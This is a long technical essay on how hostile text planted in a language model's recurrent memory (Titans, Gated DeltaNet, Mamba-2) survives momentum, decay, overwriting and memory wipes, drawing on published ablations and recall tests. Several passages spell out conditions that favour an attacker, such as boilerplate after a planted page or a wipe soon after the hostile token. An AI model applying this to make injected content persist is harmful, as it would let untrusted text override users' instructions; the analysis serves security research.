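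Repeating a hostile sentence adds little to its peak in the momentum buffer, because the sentence does not write in a steady direction. If it has 20 tokens with different keys, each key recurs only every 20 steps. By then the buffer holds 12% of that key's previous write, so even endless repetition raises the peak only from 1 to 1.14. A steady direction requires neighbouring tokens to share a key, as when a single word is repeated. Under a squared-error loss, even a repeated word falls short of the steady-direction peak of 10 unless all the repeats fall within one chunk.

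Most of the accumulation from repeated sentences happens in the memory, which forgets more slowly than the buffer. Even without momentum, a memory with a retention factor of 0.99 and purely additive writes builds up a repeated 20-token sentence to 5.5 times the size of a single write. Most of the filtering of scattered writes also happens in the memory. At the same retention factor, steady writes end up about 14.1 times as large as scattered ones without momentum, and adding momentum raises this to only 14.8. Momentum adds more when the memory forgets faster. With a retention factor of 0.9, it raises the ratio from 4.4 to 6.2.

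A matrix memory may also fail to average an outlier away because a hostile token can have a key of its own. In ordinary training, a bad gradient competes with good ones for the same weights, but a write under a separate key has no such competition. Suppose trusted tokens all use the key (1, 0) and one hostile token uses (0, 1). The averaged buffer takes in only a tenth of the hostile write, but a query for (0, 1) returns only that tenth. If the layer then normalises its output to a fixed length, the hostile value returns at full size. Averaging then makes a difference only for queries that also overlap with trusted keys.

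### Hostile gradients in distributed training

The best-developed argument for momentum as a defence comes from distributed training, where many machines ("workers") compute gradients for one shared model. Some workers may be hostile, or "Byzantine". *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) shows that a server can fail if it evaluates each round of gradients in isolation, because attackers can hide a small bias in the ordinary noise of every round, and these biases add up.

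In their remedy, every worker sends a running average of its recent gradients. At a gate of 0.9, averaging cuts the noise in an honest worker's report to about 23% of its original level, so the honest reports lie close together and a persistent bias stands out. The server then clips any report far from its current estimate, which limits how far an attacker can pull the result.

Almost none of this applies to a memory that reads a single text. The server compares simultaneous reports from workers it can tell apart, most of them honest, and each worker's momentum contains only that worker's gradients. A Titans layer has one momentum buffer for everyone's tokens and no simultaneous reports to compare. Honest workers also estimate the same gradient, whereas honest tokens have different keys and values, so their gradients normally differ. Finally, the server limits the attacker by clipping, which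 momentum only makes more accurate, and the published Titans rule has no clipping step.

A majority of trusted text overall does not help much either. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Nested Learning* that, with a gate of 0.9, the latest 43 gradients supply about 99% of an averaging buffer's content. They see this as a limitation of momentum, which acts as a simple filter on the recent past. An attacker therefore needs only two or three consecutive sentences to replace nearly everything in the buffer, however much trusted text came before them.

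### Two runs that differ in one token

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) addresses almost the same question as the definition of memory-write exposure. It compares two training runs whose data differ in one example and bounds how far apart the resulting models can end up. If the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the steps are small enough, a gradient step on the same example never pushes the two runs further apart, so the gap can grow only when the runs reach the example that differs. The retention factor amounts to weight decay, which shrinks the gap at every step.

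The core of this argument holds for a matrix memory without momentum. Keys have length 1 and a token writes at most its whole error, so later tokens never widen the gap that a hostile token opens. If that gap starts at size c, it is at most aⁿc after n more tokens, where a is the retention factor. An attacker who opens a new gap of size c at every token indefinitely can move the memory by at most c/(1 − a), or 100c when a is 0.99.

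The step-by-step argument no longer holds with momentum. After the hostile token, the two runs read identical text but have different buffers, so they can keep moving apart for another 24 tokens. With a running sum, the limit on what an endless run of hostile gradients can add rises from 100c to c/((1 − a)(1 − η)), which is 1,000c. With a running average, it stays at 100c. The trained step size is again decisive because c includes θ.

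Other assumptions fail with or without momentum. Hardt, Recht and Singer obtain a small bound partly because training draws examples at random, so any one of n examples is rarely drawn and its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A memory always reads the hostile token, at a position the attacker may have chosen. Their bound also requires a limit on the size of the gradient, which a squared error does not provide. Behrouz and colleagues normalise the queries and keys in Titans, but they do not describe normalising the values. Finally, the loss of a multi-layer memory is not convex, so even the claim that identical tokens never widen the gap fails there.

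### What Titans loses without momentum

Since theory leaves the question to the trained step sizes, experiments that remove momentum are the best available evidence, although their authors ran them to measure quality and not security. In the Titans paper, Behrouz and colleagues start from the memory module on its own, without attention, and change one component at a time:

| Version of the memory | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Long-context accuracy (%) |
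|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 47.83 | 92.68 |
| Without momentum | 28.98 | 45.49 | 87.12 |
| Without decay | 29.04 | 45.11 | 85.60 |

Removing either momentum or decay raises perplexity by a little over 7%. The paper ranks decay as the more important of the two, but that ranking is uncertain because the two results differ by only 0.06 in perplexity and the table gives one figure per version with no margin of error. The increase from removing either one is much larger than that difference.

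The long-context column bears most directly on attacks. The paper's text associates it with BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long documents. However, 92.68 is exactly the mean of the module's 12 scores on a simpler test, in which the model has to retrieve one item hidden in 2,000 to 16,000 tokens of distracting text. The figure for the version with memory as a context matches its 12 scores in the same way. (The perplexity of 27.01 is likewise the mean of two figures for the model with 400 million parameters, which is presumably the one they modified.)

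A hidden item resembles an implant because it appears once, unrelated text follows, and a later query targets it. Without momentum, the model failed to retrieve 12.9% of hidden items, up from 7.3% with it. If momentum mainly averaged such items away, removing it should have improved retrieval. The result suggests that momentum helps an isolated item survive in a trained Titans memory, and nothing in the update rule would prevent it from helping a hostile item too. The evidence is indirect, because the test does not record step sizes, and a model with momentum may retrieve more for other reasons, such as better keys.

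Removing decay hurt retrieval slightly more. Without decay, the hidden item fades more slowly, but so does all the distracting text around it.

Titans' table has no version that lacks both components, so it cannot show how far one makes up for the loss of the other. TTT, an older design with neither, averages 50.5% on the same 12 tests, far below either reduced version of Titans, but it also differs from them in other ways.

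Results for Hope, a later Google design, are similar. Its memory also generates its own keys, values and gates as it reads. *Nested Learning* reports that perplexity rose from 12.24 to 13.58 without momentum and to 13.71 without decay. It is unclear what the 13.58 figure measures, because the paper's equations for Hope's memory contain no momentum term.

### Why LaCT did slightly better without it

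Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with LaCT. They reduced a 760-million-parameter model to standard linear attention in six steps. Removing momentum, the fifth step, lowered perplexity on books from 16.12 to 15.97 at a length of 32,000 tokens. They had expected momentum to help little, because it only rescales contributions whose keys and values the model learns anyway.

The memory that lost its momentum in this test was very different from the one in Titans:

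| | Titans | LaCT at the fifth step |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | small network | one linear layer |
| Loss | squared error | dot product |
| Decay | yes | none |
| Momentum carries over | gradients of single tokens | gradients of whole chunks |
| Treatment of the buffer before writing | none | orthogonalisation |
| Already removed or simplified | nothing | four other parts |
| Perplexity with momentum | 27.01 | 16.12 |
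| Perplexity without momentum | 28.98 | 15.97 |

The loss and the missing decay probably matter most. With a dot-product loss, later tokens do not correct earlier ones, so momentum has no corrections to change. Without decay, a constant gate of 0.9 eventually multiplies every old contribution by the same factor of 10, which a trained model can compensate for elsewhere. Momentum's remaining effect is to give the newest chunk only a tenth of the weight of a chunk from long ago. This is more likely to hurt next-word prediction than to help it, which would explain a small gain from removing momentum.

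Orthogonalisation replaces the accumulated gradient with a matrix that stretches all its directions by roughly the same amount, so a buffer that has grown tenfold produces an update of about the same size as before. Momentum in LaCT can still change which directions the memory writes, but the growth that makes it dangerous in Titans mostly disappears. The influence coefficient from the Titans equations therefore does not apply unchanged to LaCT.

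Changing one part of a complete model shows how much that part contributes to it, whereas removing parts in sequence shows how much each contributes once others are gone, which may depend on the order. Liu and colleagues removed parts in sequence and did not test the full LaCT without momentum. The 0.15 change in perplexity they found is under 1% and smaller than the 0.38 rise from removing weight normalisation. It comes from the language task alone, because their two image models had no momentum.

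Momentum DeltaNet fits this explanation. Like Titans, it has a squared-error loss and decay, but its memory is a plain matrix, so momentum can be useful without a deep memory. Huang and colleagues report consistent gains over Gated DeltaNet at 400 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Some of the gains may come from restrictions on their model's gates, which Gated DeltaNet lacks, rather than from momentum.

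The evidence so far suggests that removing momentum for safety loses a real benefit in a Titans-like memory but little or nothing in a LaCT-like one. A running average with a fixed gate might keep part of that benefit at lower risk, but none of these experiments tested one.

### What the independent rebuild adds

All the figures for Titans so far come from its own developers. Di Nepi and colleagues rebuilt the model and confirmed that the memory as a whole is useful. On a test of filling in masked words in news articles, removing the memory lowered accuracy from 5.51% to 5.23%. On film recommendations, the full model scored 0.44 and attention alone scored 0.34, on a ranking measure that reaches 1 when the right film always comes first. They did not remove momentum or decay separately, so their results neither support nor contradict the ablation in the Titans paper. Their implementation was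 also small, and it fell short of the original's published results in time-series forecasting.

Di Nepi and colleagues froze the rest of the model and let only the memory's weights keep learning from news text. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes, then slowly declined. They conclude that memory updates alone are not enough for meaningful learning at test time, possibly because the frozen layers keep producing keys and values that no longer suit the changed memory. But an attacker needs much less than that, because an implant has to change the answer to only one query, whereas their accuracy score averages over masked words throughout the articles.

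## How decay removes planted content, and how long it takes

An implant only works if it is still in memory when someone asks the question it targets. In Titans, momentum can keep strengthening an implant for dozens of tokens. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba's current models use, has no momentum buffer, so an implant starts to fade at the next token, at a rate set by the update rule.

### Decay and overwriting

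Rearranging the gated delta rule separates what happens to the old contents from what the new token adds:

Mₜ = aₜMₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Suppose a hostile token has left the value u under the key p, so that a query for p returns u. The next token has the key k, and c is the cosine of the angle between k and p. After that token, the implant's contribution to the answer is

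a(1 − βc²)u

The retention factor a shrinks everything in the memory by the same proportion. The factor 1 − βc² comes from the delta rule, which erases part of whatever the memory returns for the new key. This removes part of the implant if the new key overlaps with the implant's key.

Without any overlap, only decay removes the implant, and its half-life is ln 0.5 / ln a, where a is the retention factor. That is about 7 tokens at a = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Small changes in a have a large effect near 1, where lowering it from 0.999 to 0.998 cuts the half-life in half.

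Overwriting can be much quicker than decay. A single token with the implant's own key and a write strength of 0.5 halves the implant. The fraction removed is the write strength times the square of the cosine between the two keys, so at the same write strength, a token with a cosine of 0.8 removes 32% and one with a cosine of 0.3 removes less than 5%. The new token also adds some of its own value to the answer for p, so the query returns a blend of the old and new values.

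Repeated writes to a neighbouring key k do not fully erase the implant, because they can remove only the part of it that lies along k. The factor is therefore exact only for the first overlapping token. With a cosine of 0.8, a write strength of 0.5 and no decay, the implant falls to 0.68 of its original size after one write, 0.52 after two and 0.44 after three, and never falls below 0.36.

Ordinary text writes to many different keys, which makes overwriting more thorough. Keys have 128 dimensions in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers. If later keys pointed in random directions, c² would average 1/128. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) reports a mean write strength of 0.447 across five of the model's layers. At those values, overwriting alone would halve an implant in about 200 tokens.

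| Retention factor | Tokens until half is gone, decay only | Tokens until 99% is gone, decay only | Tokens until half is gone, with random overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 | 154 |

Overwriting therefore matters most in memories that decay slowly. But real keys are not random, so some implants are overwritten much faster than others. Common words may overwrite an implant within a few tokens if its key resembles theirs, while only decay will remove an implant whose key resembles few others.

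### Half-lives in trained models

Each layer of Qwen3.8-27B runs 48 separate memories, usually called heads, which makes 2,304 in all. Li, Lou and Li (2026), in *GateSight*, recorded the gates of every head while the model read 2,428 short documents, and converted each head's average decay into a half-life. The median came to about 24 tokens, which corresponds to a retention factor of 0.97. However, 293 heads, about one in eight, had half-lives of 1,000 tokens or more. (These long half-lives are extrapolations, since the documents were only 750 to 1,250 tokens long.)

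The spread of half-lives across heads matters more than the median, because an implant lasts until it fades from the slowest head that stored it. Suppose an implant enters two heads at equal strength, one with a half-life of 24 tokens and the other with a half-life of 1,000. After 480 tokens, about a millionth of it is left in the fast head and 72% in the slow one. Li and colleagues found that slow heads tend to write less strongly (correlation −0.66), so an implant probably starts out weaker there, which partly offsets the slower decay. If the weaker writing comes from a smaller β, though, those heads also overwrite more slowly.

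In *FlashQLA*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used longer texts of 32,000 tokens to measure how soon each head's old contents shrink to 1/22,000 of their size. In 66.9% of the heads of Qwen3.8-27B, this took fewer than 8,000 tokens, which implies a half-life below roughly 570 tokens. In the largest Qwen3.8 model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, the share was 80.7%. Lin and colleagues treat anything that faint as gone. When their software divides a long text among processors, it skips the older part of the text for these heads.

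These gates adapt to the text less than their equations allow. Li and colleagues compared pairs of documents and found that the heads kept almost the same order from slowest to fastest, with rank correlations of at least 0.99. The model's weights alone predict that order with a correlation of 0.94. With the threshold for a slow head at 1,000 tokens, 173 heads were slow in at least 95% of documents and 1,878 were slow in at most 5%. The choice of document made much difference for only the remaining 253 heads, or 11%. These results are for ordinary documents, and text written to manipulate the gates may well affect them more.

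### Forgetting as a defence

Yang and colleagues present the gate as a filter for irrelevant information and a quick way to clear the memory when the context switches. They had clutter in mind. Applied to planted text, the same idea becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Every retention factor is below 1, so planted content shrinks at each token unless new text restores it.
2. The layer computes the factor from the text, so the factor can drop when the subject changes and clear out a hostile page after the model has moved on.
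3. Training taught the gates to keep what is useful later, and planted text is of no use to the user.
4. The user's own instructions are useful, so they survive.

Decay does shrink planted content, though in the slow heads this may take most of a session. The first problem is with the claim about clearing. If all four claims were true, the memory would clean itself with little downside.

In Gated DeltaNet, a single decay factor multiplies a head's whole memory. Cerruti and colleagues call this forgetting "state-wide", in contrast to the delta rule's key-specific correction. If the factor falls to 0.01 at the end of a hostile page, the head loses 99% of the implant and of everything else it held. A scalar gate can't remove a larger share of the implant than of legitimate content of the same age.

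Legitimate content is usually older, too. In an agent's session the user's instructions tend to come first and the web page later. With a retention factor of 0.99 and 300 tokens between them, decay has already reduced the instruction to 5% of its original size by the time the implant arrives at full strength. Every later factor multiplies both equally, so the implant keeps that twentyfold lead for the rest of the session. Decay removes by age, and here the trusted text is the older text. (The attention layers of a hybrid model can still reach the instruction directly. They can reach the hostile page as well.)

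Decay that shrinks the whole memory uniformly may not change the model's answer, because Gated DeltaNet normalises what a head reads out. It weakens planted content only relative to newer writes that compete for the same query. Dull, repetitive text after the planted content provides little competition, so decay then has little effect.

Overwriting is more selective than decay. A user who restates the correct door code writes to a key close to the attacker's, and three restatements at a write strength of 0.5 leave an eighth of the implant while sparing content under unrelated keys. But the rule selects what to overwrite by its key, so the attacker's page can overwrite the user's door code in the same way.

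The most relevant data on usefulness come from Li and colleagues, who collected them for another purpose. They defined a token's utility as how much an attention layer's output changes when the layer loses its entry for that token, measured over text that the model itself goes on to write. Of the tenth of tokens that slow heads write most strongly, 18.2% were also in the top tenth for utility, compared with the 10% expected by chance. So slow heads, which keep content longer, weakly favour content that matters later.

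The gates' tendency to keep useful content is little help against an attacker, because content counts as useful if it influences later output, whether or not that influence is welcome. A planted instruction that works has a lot of influence. The gates were also trained on next-word prediction, and an instruction in a document often does predict what comes next. The defence would succeed only if the model treated planted text as useless, and an attacker has every reason to make that text look important.

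### Recall tests as survival tests

Recall tests with one item hidden in a long text, known as needle-in-a-haystack tests, can double as survival tests for planted content, because the hidden item resembles an implant. This reading is an inference, since none of the items was hostile and a planted instruction has to do more than be retrievable. With that caution, these are the percentages that Yang and colleagues report for their models of 1.3 billion parameters:

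| Hidden item | Filler | Tokens | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | repetitive | 1,000 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Passkey | repetitive | 4,000 | 99.0 | 65.4 | 91.4 |
| Passkey | repetitive | 8,000 | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number | essays | 4,000 | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long identifier | essays | 2,000 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| Long identifier | essays | 4,000 | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

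On this evidence, 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler would usually remove an implant from Mamba-2 but almost never from DeltaNet, which has no decay.

DeltaNet's poor scores in real essays come from clutter rather than decay. An implant buried in clutter can't be read, but it remains in memory and still contributes to the answers for overlapping keys.

Gated DeltaNet's recall of an item depends heavily on the text that follows it. After 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler it recalled 91.8% of passkeys, but after 8,000 tokens of essays it recalled only 29.6% of numbers. A fixed retention factor would have removed the same fraction in both cases, so the difference must come largely from the text. Essays make the model write to many more keys, and they may also lower the gates more often. Part of the difference could also arise because Yang and colleagues trained their models on texts of 4,000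 tokens, and such models often perform badly on longer ones. If the text is the main cause, an attacker's planted content would last longer when the page ends in boilerplate than when varied prose follows it.

With a retention factor of 0.999, only 0.03% of an item is left after 8,000 tokens. The 91.8% is therefore possible only if some heads keep their factor much closer to 1, or if normalisation lets the model read an extremely faint trace when nothing competes with it. Either would favour an implant.

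Behrouz and colleagues extend the same tests to 16,000 tokens:

| Design | Passkey in repetitive filler, 8,000 | 16,000 | Number in essays, 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 98.0 | 88.4 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 31.0 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 98.6 | 71.4 | 12.8 | 5.4 |
| Titans, memory alone | 98.2 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 80.2 |
| Titans, memory as a context | 99.0 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 97.4 |

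Titans, which has both decay and momentum, still retrieves four out of five numbers using its memory alone after 16,000 tokens of essays, while the three older designs retrieve almost none. Decay seems to help by removing competing text, as the ablation of Titans also suggested. So a design with a forget gate can preserve a planted item better than one without.

In every row, better recall comes with longer-lived implants. Mamba-2 would lose an implant soonest, but it would also lose the user's door code. Under the same gates, anything that lengthens the half-life of a legitimate item also lengthens that of a planted one, and developers choose designs by their recall scores.

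A failed query is also weak evidence that an implant is gone, because whether a model repeats a planted answer depends a great deal on how closely the query matches the words around that answer. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, edited documents to contain a substitute answer to a trivia question, then checked whether small language models would repeat it. A model with Kimi Delta Attention, the variant of the gated delta rule in Kimi Linear, gave the substitute in 14.4% of cases when asked the ordinary question, and in 60.3% when the prompt instead repeated the four words just before the substitute in the document. For a model with standard attention, which discards nothing, the figures were 16.4% and 73.8%.

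### What became of disturbances in trained models

Recall tests show whether an item survives, but not how it fades. Kozyrev and Maiboroda came closer to measuring the fading in a study unrelated to attacks. They wanted to run Qwen3.8-27B with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which saves memory but adds a small rounding error at every token. Engineers had mostly kept the recurrent layers at higher precision because they expected errors to build up in a memory that feeds into itself.

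To test the theory, they ran five of the recurrent layers over the same 32,000 tokens twelve times, once without disturbances and eleven times with various disturbances. With rounding errors added at every step, the memory state differed from that of the undisturbed run by 13.0% after 256 tokens and by 12.3% at the end. The errors did not build up because old ones decayed as fast as new ones arrived.

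They also disturbed the state once, by 1%. The disturbance fell to 1/e (37%) of its initial size within 80 to 1,382 tokens, depending on the layer, and to a tenth within about 2,200 to 2,900. A larger disturbance shrinks by the same proportions because, as Lin and colleagues derive, the gap between two runs that read the same inputs evolves independently of what those inputs write.

In four of the five layers, the disturbance shrank quickly at first and then more slowly, which makes a clean purge less likely. At its initial rate, the disturbance in the fastest layer would have shrunk to a tenth after about 184 tokens, but it took 2,239. A mixture of fast and slow heads could explain this pattern, as could a mixture of keys that later text often overwrites and keys that it rarely touches. An implant in a slow head, under a rare key, would be among the slowest to decay.

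Kozyrev and Maiboroda attribute most of the forgetting to overwriting by the delta rule, because the disturbance faded within hundreds or thousands of tokens, while the retention factors in these layers imply average memory lengths of up to 62,000. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a few very slow heads can greatly raise the average. Li and colleagues' median half-life of 24 tokens shows that decay alone would clear a typical head quickly. Switching off the delta rule's correction would have resolved the question, but all eleven disturbed runs left it on. The random-key estimate does suggest that overwriting contributes a good deal in the slow heads.

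Two further results suggest that a calculated half-life may be unreliable. Random noise of 0.1% in the retention factors changed the memory state by 22%, whereas noise of 1% in the write strengths changed it by only 0.4%. The software that served the compressed model also applied the wrong scale at first to the weights behind both gates. According to Kozyrev and Maiboroda, the faulty forget gate made the memory retain everything. The model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 86.7% to 80.8%, but its perplexity on long text improved from 10.84 to 6.86. An operator who checked only perplexity would therefore have mistaken the fault for an improvement, even though, if that diagnosis is right, implants would have lasted far longer than the published weights imply.

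The study covers one model, and any conclusion about what happens beyond 32,000 tokens is extrapolation. It also tested generic errors rather than writes with a chosen key or value.

One researcher's tests on the older Qwen3.5 look less reassuring. The 2026 blog post *Hidden in Plain State* describes adding random noise to the signal between the middle layers of a small model. The similarity between the clean and disturbed signals (1 means they point the same way) fell to 0.54 in the next layer and was still 0.50 two attention layers later. By the final layer it had recovered only to 0.74. The attention layers did not repair the damage in these tests, even though they have access to the original text. Adding noise directly to the recurrent memory changed what the model wrote next, turning a passage about the Eiffel Tower into a question about cakes.

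These results come from ten prompts, mostly run on a 4-bit model with 4 billion parameters, with noise that the researcher inserted by hand. They are compatible with the slow recovery that Kozyrev and Maiboroda measured, because the model began writing before the memory had time to forget anything. Kozyrev and Maiboroda also kept the text fixed, whereas a model that is writing reads its own altered words as input, so an early disturbance can have a lasting effect on the conversation even if the memory forgets it.

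The delta rule can correct stored values, although the post also claims that it cannot and that 67% of the memory in a model of 9 billion parameters is therefore beyond correction. In the equation, the term vₜ − aₜMₜ₋₁kₜ subtracts the whole value that the memory returns for the key, in every coordinate. Suppose somebody has changed the door's value from (2, 1) to (2, 9). A new token that brings (2, 1) under the same key restores it completely at a write strength of 1, and moves it to (2, 5) at a write strength of 0.5 without decay. The 67% is the number of value dimensions divided by the total number of key and value dimensions.

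The rule cannot repair a value under a key that no later token writes to. If the text never mentions the door again, the false code stays until decay or overlapping writes degrade it. The rule also doesn't check whether a value is true, so the "correction" is whatever the newest token supplies.

### Models that do not learn to forget

Decay removes planted content only if training produces gates that forget, and *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that it may not. In one layer of Mamba-2, three of the first eight heads still held more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, the contribution would take over 1.8 million tokens to halve.

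Their explanation is that a model does not learn to forget when its memory is large relative to its training texts. A model trained on texts of 512 tokens forgot old content early in training and could still handle longer texts. With more training, its recall improved within 512 tokens but worsened beyond that length, as it learned to retain everything. Across several model sizes, the length of training text at which robust forgetting appeared grew in proportion to the size of the memory.

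A model that cannot forget old content can also lose the ability to retrieve new content. The published Mamba-2 models, trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens, retrieved passkeys almost perfectly up to that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did poorly or failed, even when the passkey was recent. This is especially bad for the user, because old planted content stays in the memory while new legitimate content becomes unreadable.

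Chen and colleagues partly repaired this without retraining. In one version, they multiplied every retention factor by 0.9999 and weakened every write by a quarter, which improved predictions on long texts but worsened them on short texts. The multiplier alone would cap the half-life of anything in the memory, including implants, at about 6,900 tokens.

Training on longer texts improves a model's recall, but it can also make planted content last longer. After such training, a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from 256,000 tokens of repetitive text. Yang and colleagues' much larger Mamba-2 model scored 30.4% at 8,000 tokens. Both models use the same update rule, so how long planted content lasts depends at least as much on training as on the rule.

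Chen and colleagues did not study Gated DeltaNet or Titans, where the delta rule gives the memory a second way to lose old content. In the measurements on Qwen3.8-27B, most heads did learn to forget. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) instead attributes the failure on long texts to "unexplored states", memory states the model never reached in training. If that is right, developers could fix the failure by exposing models to more of these states in training, without teaching the gates to forget any faster, and implants would last as long as before.

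Current research is moving towards longer retention. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to recall arbitrary pairs and found that designs with a forget gate learned more slowly than those without one but gradually approached their performance. When they trained a layer without a gate on 4,096 pairs spread over 16,000 tokens, it recalled 3,442 of them. A memory is therefore unlikely to lose a handful of implants for lack of room. Normal training leaves much of this capacity unused, because by their count only 1.7% of tokens in web text reward a model for recalling a rare word pair from earlier in the same text. They increased this reward by repeating sentences within the training texts and by giving more weight to words that earlier context helps to predict. This improved recall over long distances without changing the architecture. Both methods reward the model for retaining any earlier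 sentence, whoever wrote it, that helps it predict a later one.

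## How planted content can return after the memory is cleared

Gradual decay can take most of a session to remove an implant, but a single token with a retention factor near 0 clears the memory in one step. Behrouz et al. and Yang et al. both describe this setting. It works in Gated DeltaNet, but in Titans part of the old content returns because the layer keeps writing from a momentum buffer that the setting does not clear.

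### A wipe that misses the buffer

In the Titans rule, the retention factor a appears only in the line for the memory:

Mₜ = aₜMₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The equation for the buffer S does not include a, so setting a to 0 clears the old memory but not the buffer. The memory then becomes Mₜ = Sₜ, a copy of the buffer.

To follow one hostile write through a wipe, treat the memory and the buffer as a single state with two parts. Let m be the amount of the write in the memory and s the amount in the buffer, both measured in multiples of its original size. Right after the hostile token, the pair (m, s) is (1, 1). Each later token changes it to

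(am + ηs, ηs)

Suppose η is 0.9 and the memory forgets nothing until the fifth token after the attack, which wipes it completely. Over the first four tokens, the attack's parts in the memory and the momentum are (1.9, 0.9), (2.71, 0.81), (3.44, 0.73) and (4.10, 0.66). After the wipe they are (0.59, 0.59), and after the next token (1.12, 0.53). The memory's part keeps growing towards 5.9. Without the wipe it would have approached 10, so 59% of the attack token's full influence returns.

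In general a wipe r tokens after the attack lets a share ηʳ return:

| Wipe comes after | In memory just before | Just after | Eventually | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.00 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 90% |
| 5 tokens | 4.10 | 0.59 | 5.90 | 59% |
| 10 tokens | 6.51 | 0.35 | 3.49 | 35% |
| 20 tokens | 8.78 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 12% |
| 50 tokens | 9.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

If the wipe comes within six tokens of the attack, the memory later holds more of the hostile write than it did just before the wipe. The wipe leaves equal amounts in the memory and the buffer, just as the hostile token did, so the attack restarts at a smaller size. In the five-token case, with a retention factor of 0.99 after the wipe, the hostile write peaks at about 4.6 around 24 tokens later and then fades.

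The amount of planted content that returns depends heavily on the carry-over gate. With the gate at 0.5, only 3% returns if the memory is wiped five tokens after the attack. At 0.95, 36% returns even if the wipe comes twenty tokens after the attack. These figures are derived from the equations, and nobody appears to have wiped a trained Titans memory and measured what came back. Later tokens that use the hostile key would correct some of the returned content.

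Another way to see the effect is to eliminate the buffer from the equations, as Huang and colleagues do for Momentum DeltaNet. For Titans the same step gives

Mₜ = aₜMₜ₋₁ + ηₜ(Mₜ₋₁ − aₜ₋₁Mₜ₋₂) − θₜ∇ℓ

The bracketed term is the latest change to the memory, excluding decay. Setting aₜ to 0 discards the memory's previous contents but keeps a fraction ηₜ of that change.

### What a true reset takes

A true reset needs a retention factor of 0 and a carry-over gate of 0 at the same token. Behrouz and colleagues describe the first setting in a passage on clearing the memory and the second in a separate passage on dropping past surprise when the context changes. The equations don't require the two to occur together. Training might link them, since the layer computes both gates from the same token and, as Waide and Lieck note, learns both in the outer loop (the ordinary training of the whole model).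 Whether it does is an open question.

The order of the gates matters if they act at different tokens. Closing the carry-over gate first removes the hostile write from the buffer, and the wipe then removes it from the memory. If the wipe comes first, the memory has taken in 0.59 of the write by the time the carry-over gate closes, and that portion stays until decay removes it.

A long wipe also works. If the retention factor stays at 0 for many tokens, the memory remains a copy of the buffer while the buffer drains, but during that time it keeps new content no longer than the buffer does. With a carry-over gate of 0.9, about 10% of the hostile write remains after 22 tokens and about 1% after 44. Behrouz and colleagues mention a faster variant of Titans, which they did not use in their experiments, that sets the gates once per chunk. A wipe in that variant would last for the whole chunk, and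 only about 0.1% of an earlier hostile write would remain after 64 tokens.

Momentum DeltaNet can't fully reset in one token because its carry-over gate has a floor. At the floors that Huang and colleagues compared, the buffer needs three to five tokens to fall below 1%. They also cap the write strength at 1 minus the retention factor. When the retention factor is 0, the cap is 1, so the token that clears the memory may also write the entire buffer into it. With a carry-over gate of 0.9 and a wipe five tokens after the attack, the memory would then return 59% of the hostile value, compared with a peak of about 8% without a wipe. This would require the write strength to reach its cap on the same token that clears the memory, which the equations permit but no published measurement has shown.

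The Titans reset also has a smaller flaw. The gradient at the wiping token compares the new value with what the memory returned *before* the wipe. Suppose the old memory returned (0, 5) for the door's key, both gates go to 0, and the wiping token carries the door's key and the value (2, 1). If a token writes a tenth of its error, the memory now returns (0.2, −0.4). An empty memory would return (0.2, 0.1) after the same write, so a tenth of the old content remains with its sign reversed. With chunked gradients, the same kind of comparison occurs at every token from the wipe to the end of the chunk. Gated DeltaNet and Momentum DeltaNet avoid this because they measure the error against the memory after it has shrunk.

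### Recent text gains on old text

In a memory without momentum, decay shrinks an instruction and planted content by the same factor, but in Titans, which uses momentum, a wipe changes their relative strength.

Suppose a user's instruction arrives 200 tokens before the hostile token, the wipe comes five tokens after it, the carry-over gate is 0.9 and there is no other decay. Just before the wipe, the memory holds 10 units of the instruction and 4.1 of the hostile write. Just after the wipe, it holds less than a billionth of a unit of the instruction and 0.59 of the hostile write. A partial wipe also eventually leaves more of the hostile write than of the instruction. If the layer keeps a tenth of its memory, the instruction drops from 10 to 1, while the hostile write drops to 1.0 and then climbs back to 6.3.

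The remainder's small absolute size gives little protection, because Titans normalises the memory layer's output, and for a while after the wipe the memory holds almost nothing except the buffer's contents. The effect is strongest for whatever came last before the wipe, hostile or not, so if that was the user's question, the question returns.

### Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 have nothing to write back

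With a retention factor of 0, the gated delta rule reduces to

Mₜ = βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Only the current token's pair remains, no matter how recent the attack was. Mamba-2 gives the same result without the write strength. In the public code for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, the Gated DeltaNet function accepts one initial state and can return one final state, with no place for a momentum buffer.

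The one local exception is the short convolution on the keys and values, which Titans adopted from these designs. The convolution typically spans four tokens, so if the token that wipes the memory comes within three tokens after the hostile one, its key and value may carry traces of the hostile token. Real gates also only approach 0. The vLLM function takes the logarithm of the retention factor, and that logarithm would have to be minus infinity for a perfect wipe.

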